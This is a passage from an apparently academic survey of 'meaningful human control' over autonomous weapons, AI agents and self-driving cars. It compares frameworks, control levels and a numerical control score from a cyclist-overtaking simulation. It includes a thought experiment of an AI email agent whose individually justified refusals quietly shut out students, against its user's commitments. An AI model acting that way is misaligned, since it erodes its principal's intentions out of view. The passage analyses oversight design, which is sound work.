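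A programmer can force an answer by giving each year of life gained a weight *w* and each month of waiting a weight *v*. Patient A scores 20*w* + 6*v*, and patient B scores 8*w* + 30*v*. A scores higher if 12*w* > 24*v*, which means that a year of life gained counts for more than two months of waiting. The files don't determine the ratio of *w* to *v*, so whoever sets it effectively decides which patient is chosen.

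A system that gives the organ to A and one that gives it to B both meet the requirement to "respond to the relevant reasons". The first would switch to B if A no longer needed the organ, and the second would switch to A if B recovered. Testers could work out the ratio each system uses by varying the facts, but they couldn't find out which ratio is right.

Philosophers disagree about why such cases arise. Some think comparisons like "has the stronger claim" are vague. On one version of this view, there may be a correct answer that nobody can know, which wouldn't help the programmer much.

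Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale doesn't help either, because ranking reasons on it requires a common unit that may not exist. This objection seems partly unfair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only need to put reasons in order, which they can do without measuring them. But their order doesn't settle the organ case, where the two patients' claims are about equally distant from the surgeon's next action.

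Kozlovski considers two ways to choose. One is to interpret the standard more precisely, for example by taking "need" to mean the risk of dying this month. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. It is still unclear whether either method could work inside a machine. A system could also decline to make a recommendation, though such a system wouldn't be much use if these cases were common.

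The problem affects tracing too, because the doctor may have to justify the recommendation. If the system cites A's age, she learns of a consideration in A's favour but not why it outweighed B's longer wait. Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may show that the decision didn't rest on a clearly bad reason. It doesn't give the doctor enough to defend the choice or to recognise its values as her own. A specification for such a system should therefore state the trade-offs, who chose them, and what the system does when nobody has chosen one.

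### Whether the two conditions close the gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, these concern who deserves blame, who owes others an explanation, which officials answer to the public, and who has a duty to prevent harm. They argue that designing whole systems of people and machines for meaningful human control can address all four.

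Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there is any responsibility gap. On their view, either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. If the drone destroys an ambulance even though everyone involved took proper care, the deaths are a terrible accident, but if someone cut corners in testing, that person is to blame. They care more about whether the drone's level of risk was morally acceptable, and they call a shortfall here a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define control gaps more exactly as discrepancies between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two new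 ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Their argument is persuasive about blame. But the ambulance crew's families may reasonably want an explanation even if nobody deserves blame, and Baum and colleagues defend a form of responsibility that covers such cases. Under "strict moral answerability", a person whose role includes guarding against a harm must account for it regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. The machine's maker may owe a full answer as well, since one party's duty to explain doesn't reduce another's.

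This suggests that meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that someone is to blame for a harm. A commander could understand a reliable weapon, accept responsibility for it and take every sensible precaution, and the weapon could still destroy an ambulance because of a rare fault. The tracing condition can provide someone who is in a position to explain what happened. "A human shall be responsible" is therefore too vague for a specification, which should state who must explain a harm, who must pay for it (a question Baum and colleagues leave open) and how much risk is acceptable.

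### Control as an informed decision

Other accounts don't ask the machine to respond to reasons at all. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how armed forces already use weapons and derive three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
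- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have proper training.

The components serve legal accountability, moral responsibility and safety. Horowitz and Scharre think a definition that rules out uncontroversial weapons is unlikely to win support. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but still makes an informed decision.

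This approach gives designers and trainers a usable list, but it risks building the faults of current practice into the standard. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed their pilots. In its statement to the Geneva talks, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), described the components as a guide to how people control weapons that are *not* autonomous, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

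Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, offer a similar list: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with the possibility of intervention; and accountability. They apply it before, during and after the use of a weapon. "Timely" may mean from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and setting.

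Roff and Moyes are much stricter about what a human must decide. A person has to make a legal judgement about each attack, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order. It isn't enough for a general to approve a whole campaign. They infer this requirement from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions for civilians. They fear that with autonomous weapons, the meaning of "attack" will otherwise expand until one order covers so much time and territory that the commander can't predict the results.

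But they concede that the law sets no practical boundaries for an attack, which can involve several uses of force against several objects. Suppose the circling drone could destroy three tanks, ten kilometres apart, over six hours. If that counts as one attack, a commander can judge it before launch, but if it counts as three, the drone must wait for new orders before the second and third. A specification that requires control over "each attack" needs to define an attack by area, duration and number of targets.

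### When a requirement amounts to a ban

Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology thinks the demand for control over individual attacks can be "a ban in disguise". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, discusses off-the-loop weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. If a human must control every attack as it happens, no such weapon can be permitted, however well it performs. The same requirement would exclude some existing anti-missile defences that act too fast for a human to approve. It might even exclude munitions that scatter several warheads over an area, if each impact counts as an attack.

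Roff had already rejected this reading in *Magnifying human confusion* (2024). She writes that meaningful human control concerns the rules and processes by which people govern the use of force, and that it was never a demand for direct physical control, which nobody has ever had over a weapon after release. She imagines an aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses threats, selects a missile, fires it and returns home, and says that it could be completely permissible.

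Wood's objection therefore depends on how broadly one defines an attack. It succeeds if every target needs its own decision at the time of firing, but is much weaker if a commander may judge a limited operation in advance. It also does not refute people who want a ban. Human Rights Watch, which Wood quotes, has openly said that only a ban can guarantee control over individual attacks. Supporters of a ban still have to explain what should happen to existing missile defences.

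In Wood's own account, control lies in the rules that people set before launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or deploy it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also set a time limit or require several sensors to agree. A user who understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and narrow the possible results has meaningful control without watching it. This resembles Merel Ekelhof's view that control is distributed across military planning, but Wood puts more weight on what the user understands.

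Wood also denies that the machine has to track moral reasons. In his example, a smart thermostat keeps him comfortable in his office. It lowers the temperature because he is wearing a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat has failed to track a moral reason, but Wood says that it is still under his control and that he simply forgot his colleague. A defender of tracking could answer that the "system" includes Wood, who should have supplied the missing reason. They would then agree about what went wrong but disagree about whether to call it a loss of control or a careless use of the thermostat.

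Wood argues that more human involvement can even mean less control. An officer who sets careful limits on an autonomous weapon uses it to carry out her intentions, while an analyst who approves every strike that a decision-support program recommends may have handed his judgement to the program. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He doesn't say how accurately users must be able to foresee the results, which a designer would need to know.

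### Sound decisions that add up badly

Limits set in advance help less when each action looks acceptable but the overall pattern is harmful. Baum and colleagues describe a research group leader who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent is a program that pursues goals over many steps without asking for approval each time, and it deals with dozens of items an hour. Whenever it declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a clash in her diary or an unimportant topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so most of the meetings it declines are with them. The group leader is committed to mentoring and would object if she saw the pattern.

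The agent has tracked her proximal reasons perfectly but failed to track a distal one. Suppose it declined 12 of 15 requests from students and 5 of 25 from everyone else. She could read all 17 refusals and find nothing wrong with any of them. Approving each refusal herself might not reveal the problem either, and would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

Baum and colleagues propose that the group leader write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she checks the logs for patterns and revises the agenda. If students still lose out, who should answer for it depends on what went wrong. The group leader should answer if she left mentoring out of the agenda or neglected the logs, and the agent's provider should answer if the software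 couldn't represent the agenda or didn't follow it.

The secretary is a thought experiment, so it shows that an agent can fail in this way but not how often agents do. Baum and colleagues warn that agendas and inspection records could give the appearance of control without changing anything. They also leave out cases with several people in charge or several interacting agents, which would exclude many military operations.

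### What would count against each account

No observation can refute a definition of control by itself, but observations can show that a particular system fails to meet one.

| Account | What it requires | Observation that would count against a claim to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking motivating reasons | The system follows the relevant people's intentions and plans | The commander changes her plan and the weapon carries on as before |
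| Tracking normative reasons (Veluwenkamp) | The system responds to facts that count for or against acting | The weapon attacks a school because its operator wrongly believes it is an ammunition store |
| Acceptable risk (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp) | The machine's level of risk is morally acceptable | Harm occurs more often than the agreed limit allows |
| Informed decision (Horowitz and Scharre) | Conscious decisions, enough information, a tested weapon and trained operators | Operators approve targets without using the information on the screen |
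| Judgement on each attack (Roff and Moyes) | The informed-decision elements, plus a human legal judgement for every attack | The weapon begins a new attack without a human order |
| Limits set in advance (Wood) | A competent user who can foresee and narrow the results | Trained users often fail to predict what kinds of object the weapon will strike |
| Agenda and inspection (Baum and colleagues) | Written reasons, readable logs and regular revision | The user revises the agenda and the agent's pattern of refusals stays the same |

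## Design requirements and if-then rules

Observations like these can count against a system only if someone has written down beforehand what the system and its users must do. Engineers have mostly written design requirements, which describe features a system should have. Lawyers and philosophers who work on weapons have written rules that specify how much a human must do in each kind of mission.

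### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into something an engineer can work towards. They came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions and grouped the ideas into four properties, which therefore rest on their judgement and not on experiments:

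1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the machine stays inside it.
2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the machine does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a car, it might include motorways in dry weather and exclude snow. A moral operational design domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A car may be able to pass a school at 50 kilometres an hour while children are coming out, but its moral domain could exclude this.

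Engineers can already enforce physical limits. Geofencing keeps a drone out of an area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot from exceeding an aircraft's safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and often can't put a number on what matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the edges of the moral domain to stay blurred. They want people, not the machine, to decide when to cross them and whether to use the machine at all.

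The second property rules out a car whose driver thinks the software is steering while the software treats the driver as being in charge. The third depends on an ordering that they take from the human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch and others:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they can't perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. If a car warns its driver at the last second, the driver has full authority over the car but almost no ability to control it.

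Under the fourth property, people who make a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator who starts from the outcome should also be able to find the decisions that led to it, so people have to log them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but they think that without it nobody could check whether that condition is met.

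One of their examples is a hiring program that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark and gets a list of the candidates who passed, with no explanation of the scores. Raising the mark from 60 to 70 would change how many people pass but not how the program scores them. The employer has the authority to reject a candidate but can't tell whether she lacked creativity or just spoke quietly. What the program measures as "creativity" may also differ from what the employer means by it.

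In their view, a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties isn't under meaningful human control, but having all four doesn't guarantee it. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The list is therefore useful for finding what a designer has forgotten, but less useful for deciding whether a product passes.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) takes a broader approach, with nine principles drawn from work on weapons, driving, healthcare and related ideas about control. Its framework arranges people and organisations by their distance from the machine, starting with the user and any remote supervisor, followed by designers and trainers, and then regulators, government and society. Suppose a car brakes late for cyclists in the rain. The driver may learn from experience to slow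 down earlier, which is "proximal updating", or the maker may send out new software, which is "distal updating". Calvert also adds redundancy, meaning built-in backups, which the theory had lacked.

This helps with tracing because it shows an investigator who could have influenced the machine. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because somebody still has to define the relevant reasons for each system and check that the system responds to them.

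### Rules for weapons

A naval officer couldn't work out from either list whether she may let a missile-defence system fire by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, want rules that would give her an answer. They first ask what the human is there for, and find three roles:

- As a fail-safe actor, the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive damage.
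- As an accountability attractor, the human is someone a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- As a moral agency enactor, the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, takes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

These correspond to the worries about unlawful harm, responsibility gaps and human dignity that made the phrase "meaningful human control" popular.

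A fail-safe actor can be useful even when a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because the two can make different mistakes. Image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a soldier would be unlikely to do. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 2 targets in 100 and a soldier misidentifies 5. If the soldier would notice both of the weapon's mistakes, the two together could do better than either alone. This works only if the soldier actually checks the weapon's targets and doesn't reject too many proper ones.

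The accountability role comes from criminal law, under which a commander could deny intent or knowledge if the weapon made an error too bizarre for anyone to have expected. Some scholars propose that the state pay for the damage regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation repairs harm but doesn't condemn a crime, so it can't replace the punishment of individuals.

Amoroso and Tamburrini then reject any single standard for all weapons. The Dutch government held that commanders can exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for targets that planners already know about, but not for those that appear after launch. A standard that allowed no autonomy would forbid Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, whose use against incoming rockets and missiles has been largely undisputed.

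Their alternative is a set of "bridge rules", so called because they connect general principles to particular weapons and uses. The "if" part of a rule describes three kinds of fact:

- **What** the mission is: whether it is defensive or offensive, whether planners chose the targets beforehand, and whether the targets are people, vehicles with people inside, or empty objects.
- **Where** it takes place: above all, whether civilians, friendly forces or hostile autonomous machines may be there.
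- **How** the weapon works: for example, whether it learns, loiters over an area or operates in a swarm.

The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the program does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Doesn't select targets | Selects the targets and starts any attack |
| L2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
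| L3 | Selects targets | Approves them before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets within goals set beforehand | Nothing further after activation |

L1 or L2 is the default. A lower level of control is allowed only if states have agreed by consensus on an exception for that weapon and use. L3 might be enough where planners have already chosen the targets and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians. L4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons that attack objects.

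L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person. For missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same vehicle, the level depends on the order. If a person orders them to destroy one specific line of tanks, that person has chosen the targets, and the attack counts as L1 even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If the order is to hit any tanks inside a marked box, as with one mode of the British Brimstone missile, the weapon chooses the targets.

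When the line of tanks is the only thing in the box, both orders lead to the same explosions. They lead to different results if a fuel lorry drives in and the missile mistakes it for a tank. The difference between the levels therefore depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, as it does with tracking. This difference can also affect hardware. An early Brimstone worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided version that let a person pick the target.

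### A ship and a town

The first rule below is close to an example that Amoroso and Tamburrini give. The second applies their default to the kind of weapon they worry about most.

Under Rule 1, if a weapon's only function is to defend against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, a human must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (L4). Under Rule 2, if a weapon looks for targets after launch and loiters, and civilians may be present, a human must choose every target, with or without suggestions from a program (L1 or L2).

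Suppose a warship on the open sea has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Rule 1 applies because the targets are missiles, no airline route passes overhead, and the gun does not loiter or learn. The officer may therefore let the gun fire by itself while someone supervises.

The reason for allowing this is speed. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If six come at once, an operator who has to approve each shot gets about eight seconds per missile, even before subtracting the time the shells need to reach them. But an operator who wants to override the system faces the same time limit, so Rule 1 permits the weakest form of live supervision where the supervisor has least time to use it. L4 is justified here mostly because the targets have no people in them, and much less because the human has firm control. Amoroso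 and Tamburrini themselves warn that supervision of ever faster weapons could leave only an illusion of control.

If the ship sails into a strait beneath a busy air route, Rule 1 no longer applies because the weapon's surroundings have changed, even though its function hasn't. The default then requires a human to choose every target, which the crew may be unable to do in 50 seconds. They would have to either follow the default and risk the ship or break it and risk shooting down an airliner. States could write a third rule for straits, perhaps one that requires a live feed of civilian flights, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

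The second weapon is a munition that circles over a town and looks for enemy radars. Israel's Harpy NG, one example, can search for up to nine hours. In the first hour, the only radar stands in an empty field, but in the seventh, a crew parks a mobile radar beside a hospital. If no human makes a choice after launch, the munition may detect the new signal and dive at the radar. Under Rule 2, the signal is only a suggestion, and an operator has to look at the location and decide. Her decision makes her the fail-safe actor, and a court can question her about it.

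The rule also depends on a data link over the town. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can choose a target and the munition must not attack. A commander may accept this over a town but object strongly to it over a desert. The distinction between L2 and L3 is also weak when the program finds and suggests just one radar, because choosing that target is hard to tell apart from approving it.

Both rules support tracing, since they put a person in a position to answer for an attack. They support tracking less directly, because they rely on the human to supply reasons that the weapon can't recognise. An operator can't do this if the hospital appears only as a dot on a map. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want designers to give operators understandable information and the machine's grounds for proposing a target, and want armies to train operators in how the weapon is likely to fail.

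### Who checks the conditions

The sample rule doesn't specify who or what judges whether a ship's surroundings are "sufficiently structured". If the commander checks only once, before launch, the surroundings may change afterward. If the weapon checks continuously, the safeguard depends on its sensors, so a munition that mistakes a hospital for a warehouse will also miss that hospital when it checks the area. Verdiesen's proposal to monitor written norms during a drone's flight also depends on what the monitor can detect. If a person checks continuously, the rule requires the human attention it was meant to limit.

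Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich to explain what a commander would have to know. On his account, she controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

1. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

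These conditionals have the same form as those in Nozick's account of knowledge. To claim such control, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. She may well be confident if the weapon will operate for an hour over an empty sea. She should be less confident if it will operate for nine hours above a town, and less still if the enemy also has autonomous weapons. The "if" part of a rule is in effect a claim that the situation is similar enough, and that claim is weakest where people most need the rule.

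The strict default deals well with weapons that no rule anticipated. If a navy invents one, a human must choose its targets until states agree otherwise. Under the ICRC's 2021 proposal, a new weapon that was predictable and didn't target people could start at L4. Amoroso and Tamburrini also criticise the American directive in force when they wrote. It limited autonomous targeting in similar ways but let senior officials override the limits.

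The default doesn't help when a case fits the wording of an exception but differs in a way nobody considered. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the high seas and deserts as places where civilians and their property are absent, and suggest that L3 may be enough there. But fishing boats cross the high seas and herders cross deserts. Someone who goes only by the label "desert" will think that no civilians or civilian property are there. L3 at least keeps an operator who might notice the herders, which a rule allowing L5 there would not do.

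The consensus requirement would also reverse the effect consensus has had in Geneva. Once a treaty with this default existed, a single objection to an exception would keep the strict rule in place. States that own missile defences would probably refuse to join until their exceptions were in writing.

### The commander who decides to use the weapon

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, does name the person who checks. The central figure is the "deployer", normally the commander who decides to use the weapon. Kwik collected statements, policy papers and academic work on meaningful human control from 2013 to 2021, coded the requirements in them, and found that most fit into five elements. Earlier authors had mostly listed such requirements separately. Kwik puts them in the order in which a commander meets them:

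1. **Awareness.** The deployer understands the weapon, the place, and how the weapon will react to that place, including to enemy countermeasures.
2. **Weaponeering.** The deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. **Context control.** The deployer sets limits on the weapon and its surroundings.
4. **Prediction.** Awareness and limits together allow the deployer to foresee the likely results.
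5. **Accountability.** The deployer can answer for the outcome, having known enough and made the decisions that led to it.

After the attack, the deployer examines the results and uses them in the next decision.

Before using the munition over the town, the commander would read the test reports, study recent images of the streets and ask how the weapon responds to decoys. She might then reject it, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control over any weapon. If she accepts it, she could restrict it to one industrial district for 20 minutes, forbid some types of target and switch off any learning in the field. She could also close roads to keep civilians out.

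The proposals differ on how a machine's ability to learn affects human control. Calvert treats learning from experience as one way control can improve. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat learned decision-making as a reason to demand more human control, and Kwik notes that learning in the field can improve a weapon's performance but makes it less predictable. They may all be right, since a weapon can get better at hitting tanks while its commander becomes less able to foresee what it will hit. Rules that address learning should probably require new tests after the weapon has changed.

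Kwik leaves open whether the commander must also keep a live link to the weapon. Most sources accepted the other elements, but they contradict each other on this one. Kwik's framework could therefore allow a short, tightly limited flight over the industrial district with no operator watching, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would normally forbid it. Sorting the literature into five elements hasn't resolved this disagreement, which is close to the earlier one between Roorda and Asaro.

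The framework supports tracing better than tracking. It gathers knowledge and decision-making in one person, as the tracing condition requires. It deals with tracking mainly by keeping the weapon away from places where it would have to respond to reasons it can't detect, much as a separate cycle lane keeps cyclists away from a car that handles them badly. Kwik reports the view that a commander who understands a weapon poorly can compensate with tighter limits. This is hard to reconcile with another argument Kwik cites, from earlier work with Tom van Engers, that a weapon too opaque to understand can't be used lawfully.

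Kwik also claims that accountability follows naturally once the deployer has carried out the earlier steps properly. This is convincing for a reckless commander, who can no longer plead ignorance, but a careful commander is a harder case. In the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*, Kwik gives the example of an otherwise reliable weapon that malfunctions because of a reflection from a stained-glass window. No amount of experience would teach a commander why this happens. If the munition then hits a church, the commander caused the attack by launching it, but she neither intended nor foresaw that outcome. A court may find nobody guilty, even though she can explain what she did.

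Kwik's doctoral thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, provides flowcharts to give commanders the right factors to consider without slowing them down too much. A flowchart can include a question about reflective surfaces only after a tester has discovered that they cause a problem and somebody has reported it.

Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for centring on the operator and leaving out other people with influence. The framework actually centres on the deployer, and includes an operator only where there is a live link. But Calvert is right that it leaves people out. Kwik deliberately covers only the use of weapons, which excludes people who work at an earlier stage, such as the tester who knows about reflections.

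### Instructions written in advance

The philosopher Kate Devitt suggests that commanders write "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would authorise a weapon's actions beforehand, for operations that move too fast for a person to follow or last too long for anyone to stay attentive. The related idea of "meaningful human command" emphasises this authorisation more than what an operator does at the time.

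A directive for the warship might permit the gun to fire by itself between 04:00 and 10:00 in a named stretch of sea, and order it to stop if an airliner comes within 20 kilometres. This has the same if-then form as Rule 1, but the commander wrote it for one operation and signed it. That is strong evidence for tracing if she also understood the gun, but little evidence for tracking until somebody has checked that the software carries out the directive as intended. The software has to recognise an airliner by something like a transponder signal, so it would miss one whose transponder is broken.

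When a patient's directive doesn't fit the situation, doctors can talk to the family. A gun that has to act within 50 seconds leaves no time to consult anyone, so its directive needs an instruction for cases it doesn't otherwise cover. "Hold fire" is a sensible default for the munition over the town, but on the warship it could get the crew killed.

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, would give a machine a model of what matters morally, in a form it can read, before it acts. The machine could use this model to choose among permitted actions, instead of relying only on a list of them. For example, a rescue robot might have one stretcher and two wounded people. If the model gives most weight to urgency, the robot goes to the person losing blood faster. If it gives more weight to the chance of survival, the robot may go to the other. A medical officer could set these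 priorities calmly the day before, and the robot could apply them in a second.

This is the most direct attempt of the three to build tracking into the machine, because a change in the facts can change which option the model ranks highest. But the model responds only to the considerations people put into it, and whoever sets the weights decides the kind of trade-off that Kozlovski found in organ allocation. Tracing therefore depends on who set them. If an engineer chose the weights years ago and the officer never saw them, she didn't approve those priorities when she approved the mission.

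Weighted models also differ from if-then rules in how they handle unforeseen situations. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default brings in a human when no exception applies. A weighted model will normally still rank one option highest, even if the situation is nothing like those its designers had in mind. Scoring rules for vehicles have the same problem. Designers can add an instruction to stop and ask when a situation is unfamiliar, but the machine then has to recognise unfamiliar situations.

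### Whether obedience shows control

Most of these proposals specify arrangements such as who must approve a target, what a commander must know, and which records must exist. An inspector can check many of them before a mission. These arrangements are forms of available control, and a person can comply with all of them without actually exercising control.

Under L3, for example, an inspector can't tell from an approval logged at 14:02 whether the operator studied the image. Roff and Moyes argue that pressing "fire" without awareness of what is happening isn't control in any real sense.

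Rule-writers can make the "then" part more demanding by requiring, for example, an image less than a minute old, at least 30 seconds to study it, and a written reason for each approval. The first two give the operator a better chance to exercise control. The written reason is closer to evidence that she exercised it, although an operator who approves dozens of targets a day may write the same phrase, such as "valid military target", every time.

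A breach is often easier to interpret than compliance. If the weapon attacked at 14:02 and the operator approved at 14:03, nobody exercised L3 control over that attack, whatever the outcome. But even a breach can be ambiguous. If a drone's motor fails above a market and the only empty ground is inside a zone its rules forbid it to enter, the operator breaks no rule by letting it fall on the market. Overriding the geofence to put the drone down on the empty ground would break a rule, but it is also what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to do at the edge of a moral domain.

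## A numerical score for control in a driving simulation

Establishing whether an operator broke a rule doesn't show how much control anybody had. Tracking and tracing both come in degrees, so one car could be under more control than another. *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) was an early attempt to calculate the amount of control. Simeon Calvert, a traffic researcher, and Giulio Mecacci, who co-authored the proximity scale, turned tracking and tracing into formulas. A simulated car used the results to decide when to overtake a cyclist.

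The researchers first drew diagrams of what the two conditions might involve, including steering, traffic law and social values. They left most of this out because they thought that society's values alone would take extensive research and that the result would still capture only a small part of reality. The formulas therefore cover a single manoeuvre on one street.

### The car and the cyclist

In the simulation, a self-driving car with a desired speed of 12 metres a second comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way city street. The cyclist rides at a steady 4 metres a second and sways from side to side in a regular wave with some random movement added, so the gap between them keeps changing. Calvert and Mecacci subtract the widths of the car and the cyclist from the width of the lane, which leaves 1.2 metres and lets them treat both road users as points.

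The simulation repeats the encounter 200 times, each for up to 60 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, the car either waits or starts to overtake. Once it starts, it continues regardless of what the cyclist does. To get past, it has to gain 12 metres on the cyclist, which takes 1.5 seconds when it is 8 metres a second faster. If the cyclist sways into its path during that time, the simulation records a "bad experience". On a real street, this would be a collision unless someone or something intervened.

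### From two conditions to one number

The score for meaningful human control is a sum of two parts, and the first part is itself a sum:

control = tracking + tracing

tracking = safety + time

The safety term represents a general human wish not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe, and the time term represents the driver's wish to finish the journey quickly. Each term measures, from 0 to 1, how well the car's behaviour satisfies the corresponding wish.

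Safety depends on the gap between the car and the cyclist (*w*), the distance from the car to the centre line (*u*) and the car's speed (*v*). With the published settings, the formula is:

safety = [log(*w* / *v*) + log(*u* / *v*)] / 5

Calvert and Mecacci replace any negative result with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. They chose logarithms because danger rises steeply as a car gets very close to something.

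As printed, this formula always gives a safety score of 0 on the simulated street. Neither distance can be much more than 1.2 metres, and the car has to exceed 4 metres a second to pass, so both fractions are well below 1 and both logarithms are negative. Under the rule for overtaking, a car with that score would never overtake, yet the published results show one that does. The program probably scaled the distances or the speed in a way that the printed formula leaves out, so any example worked by hand has to assume a value for safety.

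The time term depends mostly on *T*, the time the car takes to get past, and partly on how close it is to its desired speed:

time = 0.8 / ∛*T* + 0.2 × (12 − |*v* − 12|) / 12

At 12 metres a second, the second part is always 0.2. If *T* is in seconds, the whole term is 1 when the car gets past in one second, 0.6 when it takes 8 seconds and about 0.47 when it takes 27.

The tracing score is a product:

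tracing = knowledge × capacity

Knowledge starts at a base level of 0.4 and rises with the number of encounters so far (*k*):

knowledge = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 1 / *k*ʰ)

The exponent *h* sets how quickly knowledge grows with experience. The published settings do not include a value for it, but if *h* is 1, knowledge is 0.4 at the first encounter, 0.94 at the tenth and 0.997 at the two-hundredth.

Capacity depends on how often overtaking has gone badly. Here *d* is the base capacity and *q* is a penalty factor:

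capacity = *d* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *q* × share of bad encounters)

Calvert and Mecacci set *d* to 0.5 and *q* to 2. If 10 per cent of encounters have been bad, then:

capacity = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.9

Capacity can fall below the base capacity, despite the name. It falls to 0.5 when half of the encounters are bad and to 0 when all of them are.

The car overtakes when this condition holds:

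2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > time

The 2 only balances the scales of the terms and has no physical meaning. The time term measures how well the car is satisfying the wish to arrive quickly. It falls while the car waits, which makes the condition for overtaking easier to meet. The wish therefore encourages overtaking, as it should, although the term may look as if it is on the wrong side.

Suppose the car is on its tenth encounter and one has gone badly. Knowledge is 0.94 (with *h* = 1) and capacity is 0.9, so tracing is about 0.85. If the time term is 0.6 and we assume a safety score of 0.5, tracking is 1.1 and control is about 1.95. The left side of the rule is also about 0.85, which is more than 0.6, so the car overtakes.

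The same car would have waited on its first encounter. Its capacity would have been 1, because nothing had gone wrong yet, but its knowledge would have been only 0.4, so the left side would have been 0.4. It would have needed a safety score above 0.75 to overtake, whereas by the tenth encounter about 0.36 is enough. The rule therefore lets the car accept less safety as it gains experience. Another part of the model has the opposite effect, because each bad encounter adds one centimetre to the gap used in later ones.

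### What happened over 200 encounters

As the car gained experience, bad encounters became rarer, it got past the cyclist sooner, and the control score rose. Calvert and Mecacci attribute the rise to better scores for safety and travel time, together with greater knowledge and capacity. The car could also have learned to adjust its speed, but it stayed at 12 metres a second, so its driving improved through changes in when it passed and how much room it left.

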